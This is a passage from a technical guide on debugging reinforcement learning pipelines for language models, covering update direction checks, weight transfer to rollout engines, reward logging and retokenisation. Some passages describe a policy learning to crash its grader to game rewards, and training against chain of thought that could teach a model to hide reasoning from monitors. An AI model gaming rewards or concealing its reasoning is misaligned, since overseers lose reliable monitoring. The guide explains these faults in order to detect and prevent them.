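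Low-probability tokens have a disproportionate influence, as in the example. In *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) took single steps of plain gradient descent on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that was learning logic puzzles. Among tokens with a positive advantage and a probability above 0.75, slightly fewer than half became more likely. When they updated only tokens with a probability below 0.25, the changes across all tokens looked much like those from the full update. High-probability tokens moved more in this low-probability-only update than when they were the only tokens updated.

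*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) examines a search agent whose wrong answers began with long, improbable reasoning, while its right answers were short and high-probability. Because the wrong answers were long and improbable, they contributed many large negative gradients, which the paper links to a downward spiral in training.

### The 17.3% result

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* uses the direction check to explain why its bypass run got worse. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and recomputed the log-probabilities of past rollouts after the updates. Over the first 10 steps, 17.3% of the changes in token log-probability went against the sign of the advantage with the ordinary engine, compared with none with VeXact, which matches the trainer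 bit for bit. They conclude that the updates weren't carrying over from the trainer to the engine.

The zero is surprising because answers to the same question often share an opening, and those tokens can't all move the right way. The count may have left out some tokens or treated unchanged probabilities as correct, but the paper's two-sentence account doesn't include the counting rule. Yang and colleagues also show that wrong-way changes can be common for reasons unrelated to the engine.

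Part of the 17.3% may be measurement noise. An ordinary engine can give the same token slightly different log-probabilities in two passes, and VeXact removes this variation. Suppose every true change had the right sign and the same size, and the noise were normally distributed. Noise alone would then make 17.3% of the measured signs wrong if the true change were 0.94 times the standard deviation of the noise.

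The two runs used the same model and data, so the comparison is still good evidence that the engine affects the result. But it covers only ten steps with one small model and one easy dataset. Although the researchers repeated their longer training runs with other seeds and a Llama model, they report the direction count only for this case. So neither 17.3% nor zero is a sensible pass mark for another pipeline.

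A tester can measure the noise by scoring the batch twice without an optimiser step in between. Any difference between the two scorings is noise, and the sign count should include only tokens whose change after a real step is several times larger than this noise.

### Better measures than a sign count

A sign count gives a change of 0.000001 the same importance as a change of 0.1. Weighting the changes by their token weights avoids this and gives a firm prediction:

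$$\sum_k w_k\Delta_k\approx\eta\,\Big\lVert\sum_j w_j g_j\Big\rVert^2$$

The right-hand side is the learning rate times the squared gradient norm, which can't be negative. In the example with "so", a quarter of the signs are wrong, but the weighted sum is 0.0047, which equals 0.1 × 0.217² up to rounding. If the reward sign were reversed, the sum would be −0.0047. When all answers have the same length, this sum is the advantage-weighted mean change.

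The correlation between advantage and change is also worth plotting. It is 1 in the example, because the right answer falls least. The correlation is easier to compare between runs than the weighted sum, because a small change in the learning rate barely affects it, but it can't reveal an update of the wrong size.

Neither measure shows that the policy has improved. Coin-flip rewards also produce a nonzero gradient, so they also give a positive weighted sum on the batch that produced the update. Estimating the gain in expected reward requires a second batch, sampled from the old policy and kept out of training:

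$$\Delta J\approx\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\frac{\pi_{\theta'}(o_i\mid q_i)}{\pi_\theta(o_i\mid q_i)}-1\Big)(r_i-b_i)$$

Here θ′ is the new weights, N is the number of answers in the second batch, and b_i is the average reward of the other answers to the same question. The predicted value of this number is the dot product of the second batch's gradient, computed with the same r_i − b_i, and the actual change in the weights. If the two values disagree for a very small step, the gradient or the scoring is probably wrong.

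Reweighting saved answers needs far fewer samples than generating new ones. Suppose an update raises the true success rate from 50% to 50.1%. Detecting that gain at two standard errors takes about two million new answers from each policy, but only about 400 saved answers if the probability ratios of whole answers have a standard deviation of 0.02.

New answers also have the advantage of testing the engine. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Policy Improvement Reinforcement Learning* that common RL methods never measure the effect of an update. Their method compares each new batch's average reward with the average over several earlier batches, then uses the result to reinforce or partly reverse the previous update. This is a coarse way to find bugs, because the noise in one batch average would hide a gain as small as 0.001.

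### Step size, momentum and clipping

Halving the learning rate should halve every change in probability. If it doesn't, the step is either too large for the first-order formula or so small that rounding error dominates. Storing the trainer's weights in 32 bits widens the range of usable step sizes.

The formula for Δ_k assumes plain gradient descent. Adam rescales the gradient for each weight separately, so the prediction should use the actual change in the weights, Δθ:

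$$\Delta_k\approx\langle g_k,\Delta\theta\rangle$$

Forward-mode automatic differentiation can compute how a change in the weights affects the probabilities of all tokens in one pass. It also accounts for weight decay and any limit on the gradient norm. With a fresh optimiser and no weight decay, Adam's first step still gives a positive weighted sum. With leftover momentum, the sum can be negative even in a correct trainer, because the weights may still be moving in an earlier direction. A test of the reward should therefore start with a fresh optimiser or use plain gradient descent.

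Clipping should be inactive in the first step if all the ratios start at one. In later steps on the same batch, a clipped token has a weight of zero, but its probability can keep changing because of the other tokens. *OR Else* (2026) replaced GRPO's clipped loss with another loss that also gives some tokens no gradient, and the policy still moved a long way over four passes through each batch. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) reports that clipping can turn the whole update away from the on-policy gradient, even when the gradient norm is similar. The direction check is easiest to interpret after one step. For several steps, the tester has to recompute the token weights before each step.

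### The same change in the rollout engine

The first half of the test uses only the trainer's scores. In the second half, the tester has the rollout engine score the saved tokens, copies the new weights to it, and has it score the tokens again. The change in each token's score should match the change the trainer measured. A constant numerical gap between the two programs doesn't affect this comparison, because it shifts the engine's before and after scores equally.

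| Change in the trainer | Change in the engine | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | The same | The transfer works |
| Clear | None beyond noise | The weights never arrived, or the engine reused old results |
| Clear | That of the previous update | The weights arrive one update late |
| Clear | Different | Some layers are missing or wrongly converted |
| None | None | The optimiser step did nothing |

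A delay of one update may be intentional in an asynchronous system, but it should match the configuration.

Cached results can make the second score wrong, because the test scores the same text twice and engines save intermediate results for text they have already processed. According to vLLM's *Async RL*, the identifiers of these saved results don't depend on the model's weights, so the engine can reuse results from the old policy. The tester should clear the cache after copying in the new weights, or use vLLM's option to label requests with a weight version.

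An ordinary RL step may be too small to distinguish from the engine's noise, so the transfer test should use a deliberately large step and discard the resulting weights. Spot checks of individual weights are also unreliable. Hugging Face found that about 99% of BF16 weights are bit-identical between consecutive RL steps. If the changed weights were spread evenly, ten weights picked at random would all be unchanged about 90% of the time, even after a perfect transfer. vime recommends saving every parameter the engine loads and comparing the full set with the checkpoint.

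The example code in vLLM's *New Weight Syncing* tests weight transfer by switching between two distinct models. The engine starts with the base version of Qwen3-1.7B and receives the weights of the post-trained version while it is answering 13 prompts. A fresh engine loaded with the post-trained version then continues each answer from the point where the weights changed. On NVIDIA hardware, the two engines' continuations must match on every token. If the transfer were broken, they would match on about 0% of prompts. Two consecutive RL checkpoints would make this a much weaker test, because they often produce the same text when the engine always picks the likeliest token.

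### When the new weights don't arrive

Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing* uses the term "colocated mode" for a setup in which the trainer and inference engine take turns on the same GPUs. The engine can sleep during training to free GPU memory. In vLLM, level 1 sleep moves the engine's weights to CPU memory, and level 2 discards them.

Verma lists a fault in TRL that occurs when GRPO runs with shared GPUs and sleep mode. After the engine wakes, it doesn't receive the new weights. The reward never moves, and the software gives no warning. The trainer's weights can still change at every step, so the direction check would pass in the trainer and fail in the engine.

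Verma also describes a more obvious fault in verl, where the engine produces gibberish after the first transfer following level 2 sleep. The recommended precautions are to pin the software versions, test the transfer after waking, and prefer level 1 unless those exact versions have passed a level 2 test together. But a missed copy is probably harder to notice at level 1, because the engine can restore its old weights and keep generating fluent text.

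The problem also occurs outside language models and sleep mode. In the forum post *Actor weights don't seem to propagate from the Learner to the EnvRunner*, a user of the general RL library RLlib reports that the trainer's weights kept changing while the sampler's hardly changed. vLLM (2026) introduced a standard transfer interface because each training framework had its own improvised code. A shared interface should reduce such faults, but the framework still has to call it after every update, so the test is worth repeating after the second update and after any software version change.

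## Is the reward on the chart the reward in the gradient?

The direction check starts from saved rewards, but a trainer usually stores several numbers called rewards. The reward function returns a raw score. The trainer may then add other components, subtract a penalty, limit the range, rescale the result, subtract a baseline and distribute the result across the tokens. A training chart shows the average of one of these numbers, but the policy update uses only the last one, the token weight.

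### Seven versions of one reward

The table follows the running example through a pipeline that has all of these steps, though few real pipelines do. All four answers get 0.1 for correct formatting, and a KL penalty subtracts 0.2 from the right answer's reward.

| Version | Right answer | Each wrong answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Sum of components | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.35 |
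| After the KL penalty | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
| After clipping at 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.275 |
| Divided by a running scale of 0.4 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| Advantage | 1.732 | −0.577 | 0 |
| Token weight | 0.00433 | −0.00144 | 0 |

A chart of this batch could show anything from 0 to 0.69, depending on which version of the reward it plots, but the gradient would be the same. This is only because three of the four answers have equal rewards, so GRPO's normalisation undoes whatever the earlier steps did to the gap between those three and the fourth. In a more varied group, the penalty and the clipping would change the advantages too.

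With a group baseline, the average advantage is zero in every batch, so a chart of it can't show progress. A useful chart has to plot the reward before the baseline is subtracted. It is therefore normal that the charted reward differs from the value used in the gradient, and the tester has to check that the steps between the two are the intended ones.

### What the frameworks plot

TRL's PPO trainer plots three versions of the reward. Hugging Face documents `objective/scores` as the average score from the reward model, `objective/non_score_reward` as the KL penalty, and `objective/rlhf_reward` as the score minus the penalty. It advises users to watch `objective/rlhf_reward`, which should keep rising. But with TRL's default penalty coefficient of 0.05, a rise of 10 in the KL per answer cancels a rise of 0.5 in the score, so this curve can stay flat while the reward model's scores improve.

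Even the curve named "scores" may not show the reward model's raw output. Hugging Face recommends subtracting a fixed penalty from the score of any answer that doesn't finish with an end-of-text token, and its example command sets the penalty to 1. If the trainer logs scores after this subtraction, and the share of answers missing the token falls from 40% to zero during training, the logged average rises by 0.4 with no change in the reward model's average output.

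The example configuration in NVIDIA's *An In-Depth Walkthrough of PPO in NeMo RL* rescales rewards from the range 0 to 1 to the range −1 to 1, and subtracts up to 1 from the reward for answers that approach the length limit. A correct answer at the limit ends up with a reward of 0 if the code rescales first and −1 if it applies the penalty first. NVIDIA's list of PPO metrics includes the average return, which is calculated from the same rewards as the advantages, so comparing it with the reward curve can reveal such changes.

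In verl or any other framework, a short test can determine which version of the reward a curve shows. The tester makes the reward function return an unusual constant, such as 0.37, and reads the chart. With NVIDIA's stretching, the curve would be at 0.37 if it shows the raw reward and at −0.26 if it shows the stretched one. Turning on the other steps one at a time, with known values, shows which of them the curve includes.

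### A rising average and a falling accuracy

The gap is most harmful when the reward has several components. Suppose an answer earns 1 for being right, plus 0.5 for each source it cites, up to four sources. Of four answers, the only right one cites no sources, one wrong answer cites four, and the other two wrong answers cite two each. The last three columns show the advantages under three ways of combining the components.

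| Answer | Correctness | Sources | Total | Plain sum | Normalised separately | Gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.577 | 0.318 | 1.732 |
| Wrong, four sources | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.732 | 0.837 | −0.577 |
| Wrong, two sources (each) | 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.577 | −0.577 | −0.577 |

With the plain sum, the advantage of 1.732 goes to a wrong answer. Each of its tokens gets a weight of 0.00433, while each token of the right answer gets −0.00144. If training continues until every answer is wrong and cites four sources, the average reward will rise from 1.25 to 2 while accuracy falls from 25% to zero.

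Verma saw this pattern in a search agent trained on a plain sum of reward components. The agent got better at grounding its answers in what it retrieved, keeping costs down and avoiding redundant searches, but fewer of its answers exactly matched the reference. The training score looked healthy throughout. Verma argues that this happened because the component that is easiest to improve dominates a plain sum, and that component is rarely correctness. Verma also warns that a component with a large variance can dominate even with a small coefficient, so a developer should check how much each component contributes.

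One way to measure a component's contribution is to divide its covariance with the total reward by the variance of the total. These shares add up to 1. In the example, sources have a share of 1.33 and correctness has a share of −0.33, although the maximum points for sources are only twice those for correctness. A negative share for correctness is a good reason to stop a run and read some answers.

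Verma's remedy is a gate that pays for the extras only when the answer is right. The search agent's version was

$$R=F_1+F_1\cdot\mathrm{sigmoid}(F_1)\cdot(\text{extras})$$

where F₁ measures the overlap between the answer and the reference, from 0 to 1. An answer with no overlap earns nothing for its sources, and a perfect answer keeps 73% of the extras. Normalising each component separately sounds fairer, but in the example it still puts the wrong answer with four sources ahead, and Verma's own experiments with it did worse than gating. Gating has a cost as well. If the model almost never succeeds, a strict gate removes nearly all the signal, so Verma suggests a softer gate early in training and ungated terms for format and safety.

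### How averaging changes an answer's influence

The three usual ways of averaging the loss over tokens also change how much each answer counts. Lambert compares them on answers of 5 and 10 tokens. The table gives the weights for an advantage of 1, including the average over the two answers.

| Average taken | Each token, short answer | Each token, long answer | Whole short answer | Whole long answer |
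|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within each answer first | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Over all tokens at once | 0.067 | 0.067 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Over a fixed length of 10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Lambert warns that the first rule can discourage long answers and the second can encourage them. This is true for right answers, but when answers are wrong, the first rule halves the penalty on each token of the longer one, so a policy that often fails may learn to write longer wrong answers. The reward chart doesn't show these effects because it usually counts each answer once.

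Verma lists a related fault in TRL, which averaged over all the tokens in each micro-batch. Suppose one micro-batch holds two answers of 50 tokens and the next holds two of 200. With an advantage of 1, each token in the first gets a weight of 0.005 and each token in the second gets 0.00125, whereas averaging over all 500 tokens would give every token 0.002. Some methods, including DAPO, deliberately average over the whole batch, but it is much harder to defend a weight that depends on which answers happen to share a micro-batch.

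Verma describes the symptom as a nonzero loss when the KL penalty is off. This doesn't prove the fault, since correct averaging over all tokens can also give a nonzero loss. Verma's advice to set the averaging rule explicitly is still sound, because the TRL, verl and Open-R1 frameworks have different defaults and the same recipe can give different results in each.

### A score on the wrong token or the wrong answer

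PPO writes the score onto the last token of the answer, and a backward pass then spreads it to earlier tokens. Lambert lists a silent bug in which the code writes the score to the last column of the padded batch instead. If a batch has answers of 60, 80, 90 and 100 tokens, only the longest has a real token in that column. The backward pass in Lambert's code carries nothing from the padding into the answer, so the other three would train as if they had scored zero, even though the average raw score would still be correct.

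In PPO, even a correctly placed score has only a weak effect on early tokens. With NVIDIA's decay setting of 0.95 per token and a baseline network that still predicts zero, the first token of a 100-token answer receives 0.6% of the score.

Scores can also be attached to answers that didn't earn them, as the off-by-one slice in GRPO code would cause. Pass-or-fail rewards make this error hard to detect. At a success rate of 25%, two answers picked at random have the same score 62.5% of the time, so most swaps leave the values unchanged. A better test gives every answer in the batch a different reward, such as its index divided by the batch size, and checks that each reward stays with its answer.

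A group baseline complicates this test because it changes the rewards before they reach the loss. NeMo RL has a `raw_reward` setting that uses the reward itself as the advantage. With reward scaling, penalties and normalisation off, answer 300 of 1,000, whose reward is 0.3, should then have an advantage of 0.3, up to rounding. The tester can run this on one GPU without shuffling, then with shuffling, then on several GPUs with answers of unequal length, to narrow down where a mismatch first appears.

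### When a reward is missing

A grader can crash, time out or fail to parse an answer. Verma reports that when a reward function returns `None`, the trainer silently scores the answer as 0.

Suppose two of four answers are right, so the advantages should be 1, 1, −1 and −1. If the grader crashes on one of the right answers, the rewards become 1, 0, 0, 0, and that answer's advantage drops from 1 to −0.577. On the chart, the batch average falls from 0.5 to 0.25, which looks like a batch of hard questions.

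The result is worse when wrong answers score below zero. Suppose one correct answer gets a reward of 1, two wrong answers get −1, and a third wrong answer crashes the grader and gets 0. The answer that crashes the grader has an advantage of 0.302, while the other two wrong answers have −0.905. The update makes the crash more likely, and over time the policy could learn to crash the grader whenever it can't solve the problem.

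Verma recommends requiring a numerical result and stopping the run on any `None` during development. That may be too strict for a long production run. The trainer can instead drop the unscored answer, recompute the baseline from the rest of the group, and raise an alarm when the share of missing rewards exceeds its usual level. For the alarm to catch every failure, the grader also has to report a status, because some reward functions catch their own errors and return an ordinary 0.

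### A record that follows each rollout

Finding these faults after the fact takes one log entry per rollout, with every version of its reward.

| Field | Use |
|---|---|
| Rollout ID and group ID | Join the entries from the engine, the grader and the trainer |
| Hash of the token IDs | Confirm that the trainer received the tokens the engine sampled |
| Policy version | Identify the weights that wrote the answer |
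| Exact input to the reward function | Score the answer again, and see what the grader read |
| Every reward version, with the grader's status | Find the step at which a value went wrong |
| Advantage | Check the baseline and the normalisation |
| Number of trained tokens | Check the mask and the averaging |
| Summed token weight | Measure the answer's influence on the update |
| Versions of the reward code and averaging rule | Interpret old entries after the code changes |

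Verma's log format covers roughly the first half of this. It includes the total reward, each component, flags for parsing errors and cut-off answers, and the version of the reward code, but nothing from the advantage onward. When full logging takes too much space, Verma suggests keeping only a sample of the training rollouts. For reward checks, the sample should consist of whole groups, because recomputing a group's baseline requires all its members.

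The engine should assign the rollout ID when it samples the answer. According to Verma, verl's reward function often receives only the answer's text and the reference solution, so the grader may have no ID to log. Joining the logs by answer text instead would mix up two questions that received the same short answer, even though that answer may be right for one and wrong for the other.

The summed token weight should come from the loss itself. A stored advantage is an input to the loss, and a later line of code can still negate, mask or rescale it. Automatic differentiation gives the weight that the loss actually applied:

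$$w_{i,t}=-\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial\log p_{i,t}}$$

In PyTorch, this takes one extra line to keep the gradient for the log-probabilities after the backward pass. The KL penalty should be off, because otherwise its gradient would be mixed in. For PPO, where the tokens of one answer can have weights of both signs, it helps to log the sum of absolute values too. This measurement doesn't cover anything that happens after the log-probabilities, such as DeepSpeed's loss of gradients between micro-batches.

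### Rebuilding the token weights

With such a record, a separate script can compute token weights from the raw scores using the documented formula and compare them with the measured ones. The script shouldn't import the trainer's functions, or it may repeat their bugs. In the running example, the summed weights should be 0.433 for the right answer and −0.144 for each wrong one, or 0.375 and −0.125 with PyTorch's default standard deviation.

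This comparison catches the reward faults that the four step-zero values miss. A reversed sign gives −0.433 for the right answer, advantages shifted by one place put the 0.433 on a wrong answer, and a tenfold scale gives 4.33. Each fault produces a distinct pattern, so the script's output is often enough to locate the faulty line.

A simpler check doesn't need the exact settings and can run throughout training. For each pair of answers in a group, the one with the higher raw score should also have the higher summed token weight. If the loss averages over all tokens, the script should first divide each answer's sum by its number of trained tokens. When the raw score is the whole reward, every pair should pass. When the reward also includes penalties or other components, the check shows how often they change that order. In the example with sources, the right answer has a lower weight than one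 wrong answer and ties with the other two, so all three comparisons fail. This check can't detect a wrong scale, since multiplying every weight by ten keeps the order.

### A consistent record of the wrong reward

All these comparisons take the raw score as given, so they pass even if the reward function computes that score from text it shouldn't have access to. Anthropic disclosed an error of this kind in an April 2026 risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview. In about 8% of RL episodes, a technical error let the reward code read the model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering. Anthropic doesn't normally reward or penalise this text. If it did, the model might learn to keep incriminating thoughts out of it, making it less useful for monitoring.

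The affected episodes involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office tasks, and a small set of science and engineering problems. In some cases, the code given the reasoning included preference models, which score answers by learned human or AI preferences. The same error affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic did not know how much the error had changed Mythos Preview's reasoning, but thought it could plausibly have affected the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets.

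Anthropic later acknowledged finding more leaks after it had believed almost all of them were gone. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) quotes estimates from the company's August report that leaks affected 5.1% of episodes for Mythos Preview, 2.7% for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and between 0.2% and 1.4% for three Opus models. The August figure for Mythos Preview is lower than the April one, perhaps because it counts only episodes used in training. By thezvi's account, Anthropic thinks the exposure substantially reduced how well monitors can use Mythos Preview's reasoning, although it found no evidence that the reasoning had become less faithful.

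Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* proposes two checks, one of which is to read 100 random samples of the exact input to the reward function. If 8% of episodes have a fault, the chance of missing it is about 1 in 4,000. If only 0.2% have it, the chance rises to 82%. An earlier leak in Opus 4.6 affected fewer than 0.01% of samples, so this check would very likely have missed it. The reader also has to know that reasoning doesn't belong in the input to recognize the fault.

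The other check is to change only the reasoning in a saved rollout and score it again. If the score changes more than it does between two gradings of the same text, the reasoning is affecting the reward. Redwood Research suggests running this on random rollouts at scale. Running it on a few rollouts from every training environment would also find leaks confined to rare environments, which random sampling tends to miss. According to the post's estimate, building a reliable process for catching faulty environments before training would have taken a couple of person-weeks. The same check works for anything else that shouldn't affect the score, such as the rollout's ID or its position in the batch.

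## How does re-encoding a conversation put rewards on the wrong tokens?

A trainer can receive the correct score for an answer but apply it to tokens the model never sampled. This happens when software turns the sampled tokens into text and then encodes the text again, which is called retokenisation.

A tokeniser's vocabulary contains short pieces as well as longer ones, so several token sequences can spell the same text. Encoding the text always returns the same one of these sequences, but the model can sample any of them. For example, it sometimes writes a word as two tokens where the encoder would use one.

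### One answer, encoded twice

In an example from LMSYS's *No Token Left Behind*, a post about the training framework Miles, the model samples "Hel" (ID 3) and "lo" (ID 7), which decode to "Hello". Re-encoding that text produces the single token "Hello" (ID 4). Suppose the whole answer is "Hello world" plus an end marker, and its advantage is 1.732. The other IDs and all the probabilities are invented. The last column divides the trainer's probability by the engine's at the same position.

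| Position | Engine's token | Log-probability | Trainer's token | Log-probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hel (3) | −3.91 | Hello (4) | −0.36 | 35 |
| 2 | lo (7) | −0.05 | world (12) | −0.69 | 0.53 |
| 3 | world (12) | −0.92 | end (2) | −0.11 | 2.25 |
| 4 | end (2) | −0.11 | none | | |

The advantage of 1.732 should go to the four tokens on the left, but it goes to the three on the right. "Hel" and "Hello" are alternatives for the same position, so making "Hello" more likely makes "Hel" less likely. "Hel" had a probability of 0.02, so the correct push on its logit is 1.732 × 0.98 = 1.70. After re-encoding, the push is −1.732 × 0.02 = −0.03, so the token that should have been rewarded becomes slightly less likely, and "lo" receives no push.

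### Changed tokens, shifted positions and changed context

If re-encoding replaces "Hel" and "lo" with "Hello", the gradient goes to a token the model didn't write. If the trainer recomputes the old probabilities on the re-encoded answer, the importance ratio at step zero is still one, so the charts look normal. If it uses the probabilities the engine recorded, the ratio is 35. Clipping removes the token's gradient when the advantage is positive, but it doesn't limit high ratios when the advantage is negative. In an answer with an advantage of −0.577, the multiplier on the token's gradient would be about −20. Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026) lists unexplained loss spikes among the symptoms of retokenisation, and multipliers like this could be one cause.

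A shift in position also affects tokens that re-encoding leaves unchanged. "World" and the end marker survive re-encoding, but each is now one place earlier, so the ratios of 0.53 and 2.25 compare unrelated tokens. One early merge can misalign the rest of a conversation. GRPO gives every token of an answer the same advantage, so a shift inside the answer doesn't change the advantages, but PPO's advantages differ from token to token, and a shift can put them on the wrong ones. *GLM-5* (2026), the report on a language model for coding agents, warns of this kind of misalignment, especially when the engine streams or cuts off rollouts. At best, the run crashes because the two lists have different lengths.

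Even when a token and its position are correct, re-encoding can change the token's probability by changing the context before it. In the example, "world" had a probability of 0.40 after "Hel" and "lo" but has 0.50 after "Hello". The ratio is therefore 1.25, which is outside the usual clipping band. The gradient still acts on a token the model sampled, but in a different context from the one used for sampling. Splitting the same text into different tokens may have little effect on the probabilities of later tokens, but removing a page of reasoning can have a large effect.

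### How an agent loop triggers it

For a single answer, the engine can pass its token IDs straight to the trainer without converting them to text. An agent makes many model calls, and between them a program called a harness reads each reply, runs any tool the model has requested, and sends the result back. Most harnesses store the conversation as a list of text messages and send the whole list with every call. The server then applies the chat template and encodes the whole conversation again. vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift* explains that until recently the standard interfaces returned only text, so a trainer that used them had to re-encode it.

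Tool calls are especially likely to change because the server parses them into structured data and later writes them out as text again. LMSYS describes a call in compact JSON that comes back with a space after every comma and colon. In Prime Intellect's *renderers* (2026), a post about a library for converting messages to tokens, the value `false` comes back as `False`. A parser may even repair invalid JSON. vLLM points out that this hides the model's mistake from training, so the model can't learn to avoid it. The harness can also change a call. Prime Intellect found one coding harness that rewrote the tool name `Bash` as `bash`.

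Chat templates can also change earlier turns. The default templates of Qwen3 and Kimi K2 drop the model's reasoning from before the last user message. That is reasonable in a chat with a person, but some harnesses send terminal output as user messages, so each command the agent runs removes more of its earlier reasoning. Long-running agents also shorten their history by replacing old turns with a summary.

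Unlike the "Hello" example, most of these agent-specific causes change the text. Dong and Qin (2026), in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, constructed 15 cases to check this. Reapplying a chat template changed the text in four of six cases, and rewriting a tool call changed it in all nine. A tester who looks only for different tokenizations of the same text would miss much of the problem.

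### How often it happens and how much it matters

Dong and Qin also measured pure retokenisation, where the text stays the same but the tokens may change. They sampled 2,048 answers from each of four models in three settings, then decoded and re-encoded them. For a small Qwen2.5 model on grade-school maths, the tokens changed in 5.2% of answers with the chat template and 4.1% without it. In every other setting, the share was below 0.4%. Even the affected answers had few changed tokens, and these made up at most 0.08% of all tokens in any setting. Most changes were merges, like "Hel" and "lo" becoming "Hello".

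To measure the effect on training, they computed two updates from the same checkpoint, answers and rewards, one with the sampled tokens and one with some of those tokens split in two. Splitting about one token in 25 moved the update 0.56 times as far as switching to a different batch. Splits near the start of an answer had more effect than splits near the end. The changes also pointed partly in the same direction from batch to batch, so more data wouldn't average them out completely.

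These effects are large, but even the smallest share of tokens they split, 3%, is nearly 40 times the highest natural rate they found. They also trained 18 pairs of models on fixed answers, splitting a tenth of the tokens for one model in each pair. The model trained on the original tokens finished ahead in 14 pairs, by an average of 1.6 points, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to 3.8. Changing only the order of the training data produced differences with a standard deviation of 9.9 points. On this evidence, pure retokenisation at natural rates probably does little harm to single-turn training.

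The problem may be worse for agents, since their context changes too, but few measurements isolate the effect. *T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trained a 122-billion-parameter terminal agent and reduced the average log-probability gap between engine and trainer from 0.021 to 0.013. However, it preserved the sampled tokens and replayed the engine's choice of experts at the same time, so the result doesn't show how much each change contributed.

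Importance sampling doesn't solve the problem. It compares two probabilities of the same token, and after retokenisation the two programs may have no token in common. Dong and Qin prove a stronger result for a very small model. Suppose the possible answers are aa, ab, ba and bb, and the policy samples ab. If each answer is a single token, an update of size λ changes the balance between two answers that weren't sampled:

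$$\Delta\log\frac{\pi(ba)}{\pi(bb)}=\lambda\,\big[\pi(bb)-\pi(ba)\big]$$

If each letter is its own token, the balance between ba and bb depends only on what follows an initial b. The sample began with a, so the update doesn't change that balance. Unless ba and bb are equally likely, only a weight of zero makes the two updates agree. The proof assumes separate probability tables for the two encodings, so it doesn't cover neural networks with shared weights.

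### Keeping the sampled tokens

The fix is to give the trainer the exact token IDs that the model read and sampled, an approach called token-in, token-out. For an agent, this takes five steps.

1. Encode the first prompt, store its IDs in a buffer and send those IDs to the engine.
2. Append the IDs that the engine samples, together with their log-probabilities.
3. Decode a copy of the reply to find any tool call. Use this copy only to run the tool.
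4. Encode the tool's result and the markers around it, and append only these new IDs.
5. Send the whole buffer to the engine for the next turn, and to the trainer at the end.

The model's own tokens never go through the encoder, so "Hel" and "lo" stay as they are. The buffer also records where each turn begins, which makes it easy to exclude tool output from the loss.

The fourth step is the hardest because the markers depend on the chat template. Hugging Face finds them by rendering a short dummy conversation twice, with and without a tool result, and keeping the tokens at the end that appear only in the longer version. This works only if the template is prefix-preserving, meaning that adding the tool result leaves all earlier tokens unchanged. If E is the rendered and encoded conversation M, and n is the length of E(M), the condition is

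$$E(M+\text{tool result})_{1:n}=E(M)$$

The test takes milliseconds, and 18 of 19 model families passed it. The original Qwen3 failed because its template puts an empty reasoning block in the last reply and removes it once a tool result follows. TRL's tool-calling loop had the retokenisation bug until a fix in March 2026. According to Hugging Face's *Chat template utilities*, TRL now includes the prefix test and corrected templates for Qwen3 and other models.

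Hugging Face considers prefix preservation the only requirement. Prime Intellect is less optimistic. It tried a similar method using a dummy conversation, then replaced it with hand-written code for each model family. Some templates rejected the dummy conversation, while others silently produced the wrong tokens. Part of the disagreement comes from differences between the dummy conversations. Prime Intellect's had no user message, which caused at least one of the errors, while TRL's includes one.

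Even a well-chosen dummy can miss a token. LMSYS notes that Qwen3 stops at its end-of-turn marker, but the template adds a line break after it. Both dummy renders contain that line break, so the prefix test passes and the subtraction removes it. The real buffer ends at the marker, so the conversation lacks the line break unless it is added back, as Miles does. The short example in Hugging Face's post, which uses a Qwen2.5 model with the same format, appears to omit the line break. The engine and trainer would still agree on every token, but the agent would train on a slightly different format from the one used in deployment.

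| System | How it keeps the sampled IDs | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, from version 0.10.2 | Returns prompt and reply IDs if the request sets `return_token_ids` | The next prompt may re-encode the earlier reply |
| TRL | Keeps a buffer in the rollout loop | The template may not preserve the prefix |
| Miles | Keeps a buffer on a server between harness and engine | The server may match a message to the wrong history |
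| Prime Intellect's renderers | Extends the sampled IDs with code for each model family | Each new family needs new code |

Miles can work with an ordinary text-based harness because its server matches the returned history to a stored one and substitutes the stored tokens before the engine processes it. *Miles v0.1* (2026) warns that the loosest matching setting compares only each message's role and visible text. Two replies with no visible text but different tool calls then count as the same, so the trainer can receive a call that the agent never made.

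The replacement has to happen before the engine reads the prompt. Suppose the engine reads "Hello" as one token in the second turn, and the trainer's software later replaces it with the sampled tokens "Hel" and "lo". Every trained token is now one that the model sampled, but the second reply's context in training differs from the one the model used to generate it. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts this as an off-policy error.

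The same objection applies to an audit in *T1*, in which Yang and colleagues checked 1,402 training samples and found that 0.0000% of the tokens in the loss came from re-encoding. If an earlier reply is re-encoded in the next prompt as different tokens with the same text, the engine reads the re-encoded tokens, but their software puts the originally sampled ones into the training sequence. The audit therefore shows that the trained tokens are right, but not that every later token is trained with the context the engine read when generating it.

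### When the history changes on purpose

A buffer can't preserve a history that the harness deliberately replaces. After a coding agent summarises its first 30 turns, the next prompt contains the summary instead of those turns, so no single sequence matches the model's input at every step.

Hugging Face recommends treating everything up to the last rewrite of the conversation history as a prompt and training only on what follows. This is safe but wasteful, since a long rollout with regular summaries may leave only a few hundred tokens to train on. Hugging Face argues that the importance ratio is meaningless for a history the policy never generated. That is true when the model calls are joined into one sequence, but each call on its own still has a definite prompt and a reply sampled from it.

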